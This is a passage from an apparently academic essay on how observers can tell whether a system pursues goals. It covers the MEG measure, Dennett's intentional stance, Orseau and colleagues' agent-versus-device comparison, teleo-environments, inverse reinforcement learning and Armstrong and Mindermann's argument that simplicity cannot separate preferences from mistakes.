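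The same proof shows that a cheese-craving stone that cannot move scores zero, as Rajcic and Søgaard grant. They then replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. Here the proof doesn't apply directly, since the mouse's movements are among the causes of its being swallowed. But every policy leads to the same expected utility, so the only model policy is the coin toss and the score is again zero. If the observer instead chooses the side from which the mouse falls in as the target, a mouse that always goes left scores 0.69. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that whether the mouse collects black holes depends on how we formalize the situation. They are right, but MacDermott and colleagues list this dependence on target variables among the measure's limitations.

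Their objection about granularity is harder to answer. Does the mouse want this piece of cheese, any cheese, the protein in it, or an end to its hunger? Would it be satisfied with a legal right to the cheese? Any goal described by a list of conditions can be made more specific by adding another, as when wanting to win a tennis match becomes wanting to win it by a certain margin. If all the cheese in the experiment is cheddar, the targets "gets cheddar" and "gets cheese" produce the same score. Offering the mouse some brie would separate these two, but there is always a further condition that the experiments haven't varied, just as there was always a later date for the collector of grue emeralds.

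Rajcic and Søgaard also add a second mouse. If each mouse's best move depends on what the other does, neither can be scored alone, and the methods for analyzing both together quickly need too much computation as the number of possible decisions grows. If the second mouse's habits are fixed, an observer could treat it as part of the first one's environment. This fails when the second mouse adapts, because the model policies would face a different opponent from the one the real mouse faced.

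Rajcic and Søgaard cite these cases among their grounds for denying that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. But two observers who agree on the options, the target and the environment will calculate the same score. If they choose different targets, their scores don't contradict each other, since the mouse that always goes left scores 0 toward the cheese and 0.69 toward the left side. They can't calculate whether the mouse has a goal at all without saying which facts count as possible goals. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using the measures as practical tools, as long as researchers state the assumptions and keep to suitable settings. To study AI systems, they would rather simulate many agents together and watch what patterns of behavior emerge.

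### Looking inside the network

One alternative is to look for goals in the numbers inside a neural network. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) first addresses the triviality problem by considering how many goals a policy fits, not just whether it fits one. Suppose a coin flip decides how to generate a policy. On heads, one draws a reward function at random and takes a policy that is optimal for it. On tails, one draws a policy at random. The goal-directedness of a policy is the probability of generating it on heads divided by the probability of generating it on tails. Policies that are optimal for many reward functions score above 1, and policies that are optimal only for a contrived few score below 1. To estimate the ratio, a researcher generates many policies both ways and trains a classifier to predict which way each was generated. If the classifier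 gives heads a probability of 0.8, the ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4.

This works only where some policies are best for more rewards than others. In small artificial worlds where the agent can stay put in any state, the classifier could often tell the two kinds apart, mainly because optimal policies seldom stay put from the start. In worlds with random connections, Xu and Rivera found that the optimal policies were spread roughly evenly over all policies, so a classifier had little to learn. Likewise, if a utility on the histories of the lamp and the button is chosen at random, every way of behaving is equally likely to be optimal.

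They also use a version that compares sparse rewards, which are zero almost everywhere, with dense ones. They treat sparseness as a kind of simplicity, which should exclude convoluted goals. To apply the idea to language models, they trained copies of Meta's Llama-2-7B on school mathematics problems. Some copies received feedback on every token (a word or piece of a word) of their answers, some on ten random tokens, and some on only one. They then trained a classifier to distinguish the copies by their activations, the numbers a network computes while processing text. When tested on copies trained on a different set of mathematics problems, the classifier ranked them correctly by how sparse their feedback had been, with the ten-token copies in the middle.

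The classifier therefore detects how a model was trained. That this has anything to do with goals is an assumption, and Xu and Rivera say that nobody has clear enough examples of goal-directed systems to check it. In one of their tests, they changed 70 to 80 of the actions in policies for a simple taxi game so that the taxi got stuck in loops. Classifiers trained to recognize goal-directed policies in that game rated the broken policies about as goal-directed as the working ones.

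Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks that involved separating two clouds of points, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard infer that networks don't encode goals directly, because very different weights can implement the same goal. The experiment is weak evidence for that conclusion, since sorting points is barely a goal and they looked at raw weights, whereas Xu and Rivera used activations. They also acknowledge that their classifiers may be at fault. Giving each network points from both tasks and checking which ones it sorted correctly would probably have identified its task more reliably.

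Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) made a more informative attempt in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, citing these objections as a reason to combine tests of behavior with an examination of the model's internals. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model, navigate to a goal square through grids written out as text. MEG would score such an agent against the real grid, but the agent may have misread it. So they trained a small network on the model's activations to reconstruct what the model took to be on each square. The reconstructed maps were right for about 70 percent of squares. They blurred the walls but usually placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions. On average, about 58 percent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one.

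This suggests that many of the wrong moves came from an inaccurate map rather than a lack of interest in the goal. But the evidence is weaker than the percentage implies, because two of the four possible moves often lead toward the goal, so some wrong moves would fit a slightly displaced map by chance. The real grid also predicted the agent's moves better overall than the reconstructed maps did, at about 87 percent against 82.5. Altering the activations in all layers at once had an effect, but when Arghal and colleagues altered a single layer, the agent's choices didn't change, so they don't know whether the model uses the information they decoded.

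Arghal and colleagues' most useful result for the choice of variables concerns a key the agent didn't need. In some grids a locked door blocked the way, and the agent always fetched the key first. When they removed the door but left the key, the agent still picked it up in 17 percent of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves were toward the key. They guess that the model had learned from games to associate keys with progress. An observer whose only target was the goal square would have attributed those moves to carelessness. She could detect the agent's attraction to the key only by making the key a target too, and she would first need some reason to suspect it.

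## Moving shapes in a grid: whether a goal gives the simpler description

A marble on a tilting tray gets the same MEG score as a mouse that always finds its cheese, because MEG compares a goal only with random choice. Dennett, whose idea MEG builds on, asked for a tougher comparison. In *True Believers* (1981), he considers treating the lectern in the room where he is speaking as a fully rational agent that believes it stands at the center of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put. Dennett admits that if this makes the lectern an agent, then anything is one.

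Dennett answers that the description adds no predictive power. The audience already knew that the lectern wouldn't move, and he chose the belief and the desire to fit its behavior, just as one writes a trivial utility function by copying the behavior. A chess program is different, because supposing that it wants to win narrows its many legal moves to perhaps half a dozen.

Dennett calls this way of predicting the intentional stance. The observer treats a thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and expects it to act accordingly. She could instead take the physical stance and predict from the thing's material and the laws of physics, or take the design stance and assume it will work as designed. We use the design stance to predict when an alarm clock will ring.

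One objection is that what counts as a gain depends on who is predicting. An engineer can predict a thermostat without ascribing beliefs to it. Martians who could calculate the path of every particle in our bodies would have no more need to ascribe beliefs to us than we have to ascribe them to a lectern. Dennett replies that the choice of stance is free but that the facts about how well it works are "perfectly objective". His Martians watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors and predict every movement of his fingers. But countless other movements would have placed the same order, with the same effect on the market. If the Martians don't see this, they have missed a real pattern.

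This is a good reason to think that the pattern exists whether or not anyone uses it. But it doesn't settle how much better the intentional stance has to do than its rivals, or how to compare a goal-based description with a mechanistic one when both predict fairly well.

### Six paths through a grid

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn the comparison into a calculation. They consider a system that receives an input and returns an output at each step. A device is a rule that gives the next output, or the probabilities of the possible outputs, from the inputs and outputs so far. An agent mostly does whatever is best according to some utility function.

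The observer doesn't know which device or which agent she might be watching. She therefore gives each device on her list a weight and calculates the average probability of the observed behavior, $M_d$. She does the same for the agents to get $M_g$. If she starts out thinking that a device and an agent are equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behavior}) = \frac{M_g}{M_d + M_g}.$$

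MEG keeps the best-scoring utility function, but this method averages over the goals on the observer's list, so each goal she adds reduces the weight of the others.

In the experiments, a yellow triangle moves up, down, left or right through a grid with walls and four balloons (red, green, blue and magenta). A device reacts only to its last move and to the kind of cell in front of it, which can be a wall, an empty cell or one of the balloons. That makes 24 contexts with four possible moves in each, so there are 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, deterministic rules.

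The device mixture also allows for devices that vary their response, and its probabilities are updated after each move. The first time the triangle is in a given context, each move has a probability of 1/4. If the triangle makes the same move every time it returns to that context, the probability of that move rises to 2/5, then 3/6, then 4/7.

An agent wants to reach one of the four balloons, and each balloon has a weight of 1/4. For each balloon, a program works out the best moves from every square. The agent makes a best move except when it errs, and every error rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely beforehand. If the triangle makes 24 moves toward a balloon and each is the only best move, the path has a probability of 1/25 under that goal, which adds 1/4 × 1/25 = 1/100 to the average. Each step where two moves are equally good halves the probability.

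Orseau and colleagues report negative log likelihoods, the negatives of the natural logarithms of the probabilities, so a lower number means that the description makes the path more probable. For the straight path to the magenta balloon, the two descriptions' values differ by 6.85, which makes the path $e^{6.85}$, or about 940, times as probable under the agent description. The odds in the last column of the table are calculated from such differences.

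| What the triangle did | Device | Agent | Favored description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Went in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device, 290 million to 1 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent, 940 to 1 |
| Took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent, 98,000 to 1 |
| Followed the walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device, 110 billion to 1 |
| Headed for one balloon, then turned toward another | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent, 700 trillion to 1 |
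| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, 12 to 1 |

Choosing each of the 25 circling moves at random would give a total of 25 × ln 4 = 34.66. The agent description does worse than chance because none of the balloons makes it sensible to go around in circles. The device description does well because the triangle repeats a few reactions. If it passes through four contexts about six times each, the learning rule gives a total of about 18.

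For the random path, chance gives 138.63, and both descriptions do slightly worse. The formula still gives a 92 percent probability that the triangle is a device, because the only possibilities it includes are a device and an agent.

The triangle that takes 66 steps wanders a lot, but the blue balloon is hard to reach, and the triangle's moves still fit the goal of reaching it better than they fit any rule about the cell in front. The allowance for errors covers random lapses like these but not systematic mistakes, such as those of a chess player who always misjudges the same kind of position.

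These verdicts are plausible, but there is no known answer to check them against. The experimenter could make the triangle follow any sequence of moves, so a person may have deliberately steered it in circles. One can at most compare the verdicts with what people would say, and Orseau and colleagues leave that to later work.

### What a trivial function costs

The grid gives every balloon the same weight. For a more general method, the observer needs to weight every possible device and goal, and can do so by simplicity. The description length of something is the number of bits needed to state it in a fixed language. A description of length ℓ gets a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, so each extra bit halves the weight. If the description gives the behavior a probability of $p$, then stating the description and using it to encode the behavior takes $\ell + \log_2(1/p)$ bits in total. An observer who prefers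 the lower total accepts a longer description only if it raises $p$ enough to offset the extra length.

Trivial utility functions do poorly on this measure. In the example of the lamp and the button, the machine has 2¹⁴ = 16,384 possible ways of behaving, so singling one out from a plain list takes 14 bits. The trivial function is defined from that policy, so its description needs the same 14 bits, plus a few more to specify how the function uses them. If the policy has a short description, such as "press when the lamp is lit", so does the function, but the function's description is still slightly longer.

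A trivial function can't be much shorter than the policy it copies either. Only that policy maximizes the function, so a general procedure for finding the best action can recover the policy from it. The function is therefore about as long as the policy and predicts the same behavior, so the observer gains nothing by using it.

Orseau and colleagues informally discuss three of Dennett's examples. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain the shape of its curved path, which Newton's laws predict more easily. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when the temperature is below the setting" is about as simple as "keep the temperature near the setting". The policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game go, plays well even without searching ahead, so one could describe it as a device that reacts to the board. But that description would be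 mostly a huge list of numbers, so "it wants to win at go" is a shorter description.

The go example also shows that a goal can give the simpler description of a system even if nothing inside the system looks ahead. The goal describes the network well because the network's moves are close to the best ones, however it arrives at them.

### A fifth goal

How well a description does depends on what the observer puts on her lists. Suppose she watches the triangle go in circles and then adds a fifth goal, which rewards each move of that circle and nothing else. Under this goal, every move the triangle made was the single best one. The new goal has a weight of 1/5 and gives the path a probability of 1/26, so the agent description now has a length of at most ln(5 × 26) = 4.87. The device description still has a length of 18.01, so the odds are about half a million to one that the triangle is an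 agent.

This is unfair, because she chose the goal after seeing the path and gave it a fifth of the total weight. A device rule for the same circle, with the same weight and the same allowance for errors, would also score 4.87. When she tailors both a goal and a mechanism to the behavior, they score the same, as with the lectern. The four balloons avoid the problem only because Orseau and colleagues fixed them in advance.

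Even with the list fixed in advance, the observer must still choose whether to let an agent's goal change. The path that turns from one balloon toward another counts as an agent's in the table because Orseau and colleagues used a version of the agent description that allows the goal to change. With unchanging goals, the agent description comes to 92.14, which makes a device about a trillion times as probable. The same path therefore gives overwhelming odds for either answer, depending on that choice.

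Agents can plausibly change goals, since people do. But an agent that could change its goal at every step without penalty could explain far more paths, so the model must penalize changes. Orseau and colleagues give a change at step $t$ a probability of $1/(t+1)$. Changing to another balloon at step 20 then adds about ln 21 + ln 4 = 4.4 nats to the description length, so a change shortens the description only if it makes the remaining moves at least about 80 times as probable.

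The list of devices matters just as much. The devices in the grid have no information about where they are or what they did two moves ago. A device with a compass and a step counter could follow an instruction such as "go eight squares right, then five up", which might describe a straight trip to a balloon more simply than a goal would. Part of the evidence for agents therefore comes from the narrow limits on what a device can do.

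### A planner inside the device

Orseau and colleagues also describe a version that avoids handpicking devices by including every device a computer could simulate. The observer chooses a reference machine, meaning a programming language in which any program can be written, and gives more weight to devices with shorter programs in that language. This is a variant of a prediction method that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964.

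The method predicts very well. If some program predicts the system correctly, the mixture's total loss, measured in bits, exceeds that program's by no more than the program's length. Because this limit is fixed, the extra loss hardly matters over a long record. Orseau and colleagues conclude that the observer's initial bias quickly vanishes as evidence accumulates.

That is true of predicting the system's next move, but deciding between a device and an agent is harder. If every program counts as a device, so does a program that contains a planner, that is, a general procedure that takes a goal and works out the best action. Orseau and colleagues call such a program an interpreter for agents and note that describing an agent as a device never costs more than the interpreter does. If an agent with goal $u$ takes $\ell(u)$ bits to describe and the interpreter takes $c$ bits, some device does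 exactly the same thing and takes about $\ell(u) + c$ bits. It follows that

$$M_d \ge 2^{-c} M_g,$$

so the odds in favor of an agent can never exceed $2^c$ to 1, however long the observer watches.

The size of $c$ depends on the reference machine. In a language where a planner takes 1,000 bits, the limit on the odds is too high to matter in practice. In a language that has a 3-bit instruction for planning, the odds can never exceed 8 to 1, so even a go champion would be barely distinguishable from a device. Neither language is the correct one, just as people who grew up with the word "grue" aren't wrong to find it short. Lewis's ranking by naturalness was meant to avoid this kind of choice, but measuring description length requires choosing a language.

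The odds in favor of a device also have a ceiling, at least for deterministic devices. If utility functions may depend on whole histories, each of these devices has a trivial utility function that copies its behavior and takes only a few more bits to describe. The ceiling holds as long as the observer gives some weight to agents that never err. In the grid, no device contains a planner and no goal copies a device, so neither ceiling applies and the odds can run into the trillions.

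The observer can make the interpreter less useful by penalizing computing time as well as length, as Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior does. Planning time then adds to the penalty for a device that plans its moves, so the device is no longer a simple substitute for an agent.

But this creates the opposite problem. The agent description still gets no penalty for planning time, because it assumes that the system finds the best action. Suppose a device takes 40 bits to write down and the speed prior adds 20 bits for its running time, for a total of 60. The trivial function that copies it might take 45 bits, with no penalty for time. The agent description's total would then be 15 bits lower, and the same could happen for almost any system. As Orseau and colleagues put it, everything may look like an agent.

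Orseau and colleagues suggest handicapping agents, for example by giving a goal a weight of $2^{-2\ell(u)}$ instead of $2^{-\ell(u)}$, which doubles its length in bits. The trivial function then counts as 90 bits, 30 more than the device. A wish to win at go is still the simpler description, because even when doubled it is far shorter than the network's list of numbers. But a thermostat, whose two descriptions are about equally long, now counts as a device, and nothing about thermostats explains why the factor should be 2 and not 1.1. Orseau and colleagues offer the doubling only as an example, and describe the result as a subjective probability that includes the observer's biases and background knowledge.

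### One false move

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, ask which goals and beliefs an observer can ascribe to a system without contradiction if she knows what it would do after any sequence of inputs. They don't weight the possible descriptions. They represent the goals and beliefs together as an imaginary environment, called a teleo-environment, which sends inputs to the system and at each step may also produce a success signal that the system can't see. The observer may ascribe a teleo-environment to the system if no other policy would be more likely to produce at least one success in it. The system's real environment doesn't affect this, because the system may be mistaken about it.

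Every system has at least one such interpretation, though it may be trivial. In a companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove more about deterministic systems, whose actions involve no randomness. They show that every deterministic policy is the only best policy in some teleo-environment.

The proof constructs an environment that sends random inputs and produces a success signal with probability 3/4 at each step, as long as the system acts as the policy prescribes. After a single wrong move, the system enters what McGregor and colleagues call the doom environment, where success never comes. A system that always follows the policy eventually succeeds with probability 1. The probability falls to 3/4 if the first wrong move comes at the first step, 15/16 if it comes at the second, and 63/64 if it comes at the third. The chance of success at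 each step has to be below 1, because a system that was certain to have succeeded already could then do anything without lowering its chance of success.

Here a belief in doom plays the role of the trivial utility function, much as we could ascribe any desire to the man with the umbrella by also ascribing a suitable belief. If all policies are allowed as rivals, no teleo-environment makes a randomizing system's policy the only optimal one, just as no utility function did so for the machine that pressed nine times in ten.

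McGregor and colleagues call their result "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" and present it as a challenge to Orseau's approach. Every deterministic policy is the best policy for some goal, so an observer can't identify agents by testing whether their behavior is optimal for some goal. The companion paper objects that Orseau's method starts from well-defined classes of agents and non-agents, and questions whether anyone can distinguish the two in this way even in principle.

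The theorem doesn't refute the grid experiments, because they measure how probable the behavior is under a limited list of goals, not whether any goal fits it. The doom environment isn't on the list. If the observer added it, its description would have to contain the whole policy, so it would be no shorter than a device description of the same behavior. The theorem does show that only the lists and weights separate agents from devices. Someone who rejects the weights can't derive replacements from the behavior.

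McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework identifies which ascriptions are consistent but not which are better. They doubt that the belief in doom would often, if ever, usefully explain a real agent. They think their framework lacks a crucial part, Dennett's idea that the intentional stance works better for some systems than for others.

### Beliefs over time and a driver without memory

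McGregor and colleagues prove that requiring the ascribed beliefs to change sensibly as the system learns more does not exclude any interpretation, even a trivial one, as long as all policies are allowed. If a teleo-environment fits a system now, then after any possible series of inputs and actions, an updated version of it fits what the system does next. This is also true of the system that fears doom. The update follows Bayes' rule, with the added assumption that success hasn't occurred yet, because the system wants to succeed at least once and its further actions matter only if it hasn't already done so.

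The result can fail when the system's abilities are limited. McGregor and colleagues adapt a well-known puzzle about an absent-minded driver on a motorway with endless identical exits. The driver wants to take the second exit but has no memory, so he can't tell whether he has already passed one. He can only leave at every exit with the same probability $p$. The probability that he drives past the first exit and takes the second is $(1-p)p$, which is highest at $p = 1/2$, where he succeeds one time in four. If he always left or never left, he would never succeed.

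For a driver without memory, tossing a fair coin is therefore the only optimal policy, although no goal could single it out among all possible policies. The beliefs we ascribe to him also can't be updated in the usual way. Once he has passed the first exit, his best choice is to take the next one for certain, but he tosses the coin again.

McGregor and colleagues suspect that limits like this one will help to explain why some ascriptions are better than others. In this example, however, restricting the driver's memory has the opposite effect, because it adds a coin-tosser to the systems that a goal can single out. An observer might use such limits to exclude goals that a system could never work out how to pursue. But she would first have to know the limits, which are hard to infer from behavior, since a driver who tosses a coin at every exit may have an excellent memory that he doesn't use.

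## A player who loses at chess: telling goals from mistakes

An observer who misjudges a system's limits can mistake its errors for its goals. Suppose a woman plays chess with her young nephew and loses. She may have wanted to win and played badly, or wanted him to win and skillfully thrown the game. Orseau and colleagues avoided this question in their grid comparison of goals and devices by assuming that an agent picks the best moves for its goal, apart from random lapses. But people also repeat the same mistakes. The aunt may always overlook knight forks, for instance, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once.

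### Working backward from moves to rewards

Finding out what the aunt wanted is a problem of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from behavior. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) and assumed that the observed behavior is optimal. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they hoped to model how people and animals learn and to build machines that behave well. They also thought that a reward is often a "much more parsimonious description of behavior" than a policy. For example, the goal "win at chess" is shorter than a policy that lists a reply to every position.

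Ng and Russell found that many rewards make the same policy optimal. These always include the zero reward, which fits any behavior. Amin and Singh point out in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) that no experiment can rule it out, because an agent that cares about nothing may behave exactly like one with an ordinary goal. Ng and Russell therefore suggested choosing a reward under which the observed policy outscores the alternatives by the widest margin. This excludes the zero reward, under which all policies score the same. It would not exclude a reward for making exactly the moves the player makes, since any other move would earn less. Ng and Russell avoided that reward by letting rewards depend only on the state, which in chess would be the position on the board.

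Even flawless play doesn't fully reveal a player's reward. Suppose one player gets 100 points for winning. Another gets 100 points for winning and 9 more whenever she gets a queen ahead, but forfeits the 9 when she loses that lead or the game ends. The 9s cancel out over every game, so both players rank all strategies the same, and an observer can't tell from their games which of them cares about queens. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) presents a general version of this result for players who choose somewhat at random. However much data an observer has, she can determine the reward only up to adjustments of this kind, which depend on a value assigned to each state. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) notes that the ambiguity extends to games between several players.

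Researchers call such a reward partially identifiable. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) calculate how much ambiguity remains if we assume the agent is optimal, or noisy in one of two common ways. They point out that the ambiguity matters to someone who wants to know the player's goal, but not much to someone who only wants to imitate her. Watching her play under different rules can reduce the ambiguity. If the game no longer ended at checkmate, for example, the 9s might stop canceling out.

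### Noisy players and repeated blunders

People make mistakes, so researchers often assume that a person takes each option with a probability proportional to $e^r$, where $r$ is the option's reward. MEG's model mouse chooses in the same way.

But this model can also explain any behavior. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a formula for all the rewards that fit a policy, provided the policy gives every option some chance. For a single choice, the reward of an option is the logarithm of its probability, plus any constant. Suppose the aunt walks into a certain fork nine times out of ten. With the constant set to zero, the formula assigns ln 0.9 = −0.11 to walking into the fork and ln 0.1 = −2.30 to avoiding it. The model therefore implies that she prefers losing her queen this way to avoiding the fork, by 2.2. The same calculation works for the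 machine that presses a button nine times in ten. Ordinary expected utility could explain that machine only as indifferent between pressing and not pressing.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) acknowledges that the reward a model implies need not be the agent's own if the model of its behavior is wrong. Skalse and Abate think that any simple model of human choice is wrong to some extent, since people are averse to risk and discount the future in ways the standard models omit. The practical question is how much a small error in the model distorts the inferred reward. They cite experiments in which wrong models led to large errors in the reward, and these errors shrank as the models improved. But an observer must know which of the aunt's moves are blunders before correcting the model for them.

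### A planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask whether an observer could infer a person's goal and mistakes together. They represent the person as a reward and a planner. The planner is a rule that turns any reward into a policy, and it contains all the person's skill, biases and blind spots. To make the task easier, they assume the observer knows the whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that never arise.

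They start by showing that for any reward and any policy, some planner turns that reward into that policy. One such planner ignores the reward and always produces the policy. So if nothing limits the planner, the aunt's behavior is consistent with any goal.

One might hope that Occam's razor, the rule of preferring simpler explanations, would exclude such planners. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by description length and describe three pairs that are simple but useless:

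- An indifferent planner, which has the policy written into it, with a reward of zero everywhere.
- A greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else.
- A reversed planner, which takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the same reward made negative.

The pair with the greedy planner uses the trivial utility function as its reward.

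Suppose the aunt faces eight positions, each with one move that keeps her winning and one that loses. She makes the winning move in five positions and the losing move in the other three, which contain forks. A simple code can describe her with 3 bits for the type of planner, 2 bits for the type of reward (winning, losing, nothing, or a list), and 8 bits for any list that needs one entry per position.

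| What she wants | How she chooses | Planner | Reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To win | The best move for that, except in three listed positions | 11 | 2 | 13 bits |
| To lose | The best move for that, except in five listed positions | 11 | 2 | 13 bits |
| To lose | The worst move for that, except in three listed positions | 11 | 2 | 13 bits |
| Nothing | Whatever is on her list | 11 | 2 | 13 bits |
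| To make the moves she makes | The best move for that | 3 | 10 | 13 bits |
| To avoid the moves she makes | The worst move for that | 3 | 10 | 13 bits |

All six descriptions predict her moves perfectly and have the same length. The choice among them would matter to a program that played for her and tried to give her what she wants. If she wants to win, it should correct her three blunders. If she wants to make the moves she makes, it should repeat them, and if she wants to lose, it should lose every game on purpose.

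The program can't guarantee a good result by mixing winning and losing moves. Suppose each move of the kind she wants is worth a point. A program that makes $k$ winning moves out of 8 misses $8-k$ points if she wants to win and $k$ if she wants to lose. One of these numbers is at least 4, which is half of the most it could miss. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem that, whatever the program does, its shortfall under some possible reward is at least half the largest shortfall it could have had under any reward.

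### Why the wrong pairs are nearly as short

The exact tie in the table is a result of the code, but Armstrong and Mindermann give a general argument that the useless pairs are always close competitors:

1. Take any planner $p$ and reward $R$ that produce the policy, including the correct ones. Running $p$ on $R$ gives the policy $\pi$.
2. A short instruction turns the policy into a useless pair, for example "ignore the reward and do this".
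3. The useless pair is therefore at most a few bits longer than the correct one.

With $K$ for the length of the shortest description and $p_\pi$ for the indifferent planner, this gives

$$K(p_\pi, 0) \le K(p, R) + c,$$

where $c$ is the length of the extra instructions. This limits the odds in favor of the correct pair to $2^c$ to 1, just as a planner inside a device limited the odds in favor of an agent. Further observation doesn't help, because both pairs predict the same behavior.

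Negating both the reward and the planner in the correct pair also gives a pair that produces the same behavior. The negated planner does what the original planner would have done with the opposite of the reward it is given, so the two minus signs cancel. The new pair's description is only slightly longer than the correct pair's.

The constant again depends on the language. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that a reasonable language can express their instructions briefly, but concede that what makes a language reasonable is a long-standing open question.

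They also considered other measures of simplicity. A penalty for computing time doesn't exclude the indifferent planner, which doesn't use the reward and so runs as fast as the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three useless pairs, but not a mixture of them. For example, such a mixture could have the aunt play four positions from a written list and, in the other four, want to make exactly the moves she makes.

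### Whether the truth is the shortest description

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the correct pair is longer than the useless ones. They don't prove this, but one of their reasons is that a correct pair has to specify which behavior is a mistake and by how much. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. A policy only has to record what each person pays, while a correct pair also has to separate the taste for chocolate from the influence of the number. People from different cultures disagree about how to separate preferences from mistakes, and the same person may change their mind after hearing an argument. Nobody has found a simple rule for doing it, despite centuries of trying.

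These reasons show that the correct pair is complicated, but they don't show that a simpler description of the behavior exists. Suppose the aunt is a chess program that looks three moves ahead for a win. The shortest description of its moves is probably the program itself, which contains both a goal and a limited planner. A useless pair would have to contain the program and add an instruction to ignore the reward, so it would be slightly longer. An observer who always picks the shortest description would then identify the correct goal.

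A critic can add that, if the argument worked, it would also show that simplicity is useless for finding physical laws. One could describe the history of the universe as an empty starting state plus a law that lists everything that happens, but physicists don't reject simplicity because of this.

The objection shows that the conjecture has not been established. When one description is only a few bits shorter than another, a change of language can reverse their order. Engineers often write programs that minimize costs, and in a language designed for such programs, the shortest description of the chess program assigns 1 to losing and 0 to winning and picks the move with the lowest number. Someone who reads those numbers as rewards would conclude that the player wants to lose and always chooses the move she wants least.

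The comparison with physics is also limited. A physicist whose theory predicts every possible experiment has little left to get wrong, but an observer who can predict all the aunt's moves still doesn't know whether to help her win. And the shortest description of a human brain may have many parts, none of which is clearly a planner or a reward, so someone would still have to decide which parts count as the person's goals.

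### Asking her, and looking inside

To find out whether the aunt meant to lose, people would probably ask her. Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, argues that an algorithm can treat her answer as one more piece of behavior. She might say "I can't believe I missed that" even if she let her nephew win. Psychology books don't solve the problem either, since people wrote them too, and someone has to know when to take them literally.

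Armstrong thinks a few labeled examples might be enough to start with, such as "this is a bias" or "people are at least weakly rational". In his optimistic scenario, the algorithm learns from these roughly what a preference is and can then learn the rest from books. In his pessimistic scenario, some biases resemble preferences more than they resemble other biases, so a few examples won't be enough to tell biases from preferences. The influence of the social security number, for instance, is formally very similar to a taste.

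A commenter under Armstrong's post suggested comparing what people do with what they approve of. The aunt could go through the game afterwards and mark the moves she would take back. If she marks all three blunders, they were probably mistakes. This assumes that she wants the same things during the game and afterwards but makes different errors.

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) uses a related assumption for robots that learn from human demonstrations. A robot uses targeted explanations to collect more demonstrations, and the method assumes that people had the same reward in the old and new demonstrations but paid attention to different things. Likewise, if someone explains forks to the aunt and she stops walking into them, an observer who assumes her goal didn't change can infer that she had overlooked them.

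Looking inside a system can help too. In an example by Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house of kings and tens. Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. Perhaps she wants money and judged from the cards that she would probably win. Or perhaps she is in love with Bob, wants to flatter him by letting him win, and judged from his confidence that he would.

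Her call fits either explanation, but the two explanations describe different algorithms. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half, while the other estimates it from Bob's behavior and calls if it is below one half. Reading the code would show which algorithm she follows, provided that the quantity labeled as her chance of winning really represents it. With a human brain, a researcher would first have to find out which activity represents the chance of winning.

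### Assumptions about mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions about the reward or the planner that observing behavior can't supply. They think people already share some of these, because people often agree about who is making a mistake. Some theories make a very strong normative assumption. Active inference, a theory of mind and action, holds that an agent always does what its beliefs and preferences make best. *Active Inference* (2026) explains that unexpected behavior must then come from false beliefs, unusual preferences or incorrect assumptions about the world, so rationality is guaranteed. On this theory, the aunt lost because she wanted to or because she was wrong about the board, never because she planned badly.

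Researchers who study real choices face the same decision. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, warns that when a model omits a factor, that factor's effect can end up in the inferred reward. For example, a driver who takes a longer route because she doesn't know about the shortcut may seem to enjoy the scenery. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines which actions an agent might take in new conditions when its behavior doesn't settle which model of the world it has.

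*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves that if two possible situations would produce the same record of a person's past but call for different actions, any method based on the record fails at least half the time in one of them, however long the record is. Reliable statements of preference, interventions or justified restrictions on the possibilities can solve this problem. But an intervention only reveals more of the policy, and Armstrong and Mindermann already assume the observer knows the policy. Someone also has to judge which statements are reliable and which restrictions are justified.

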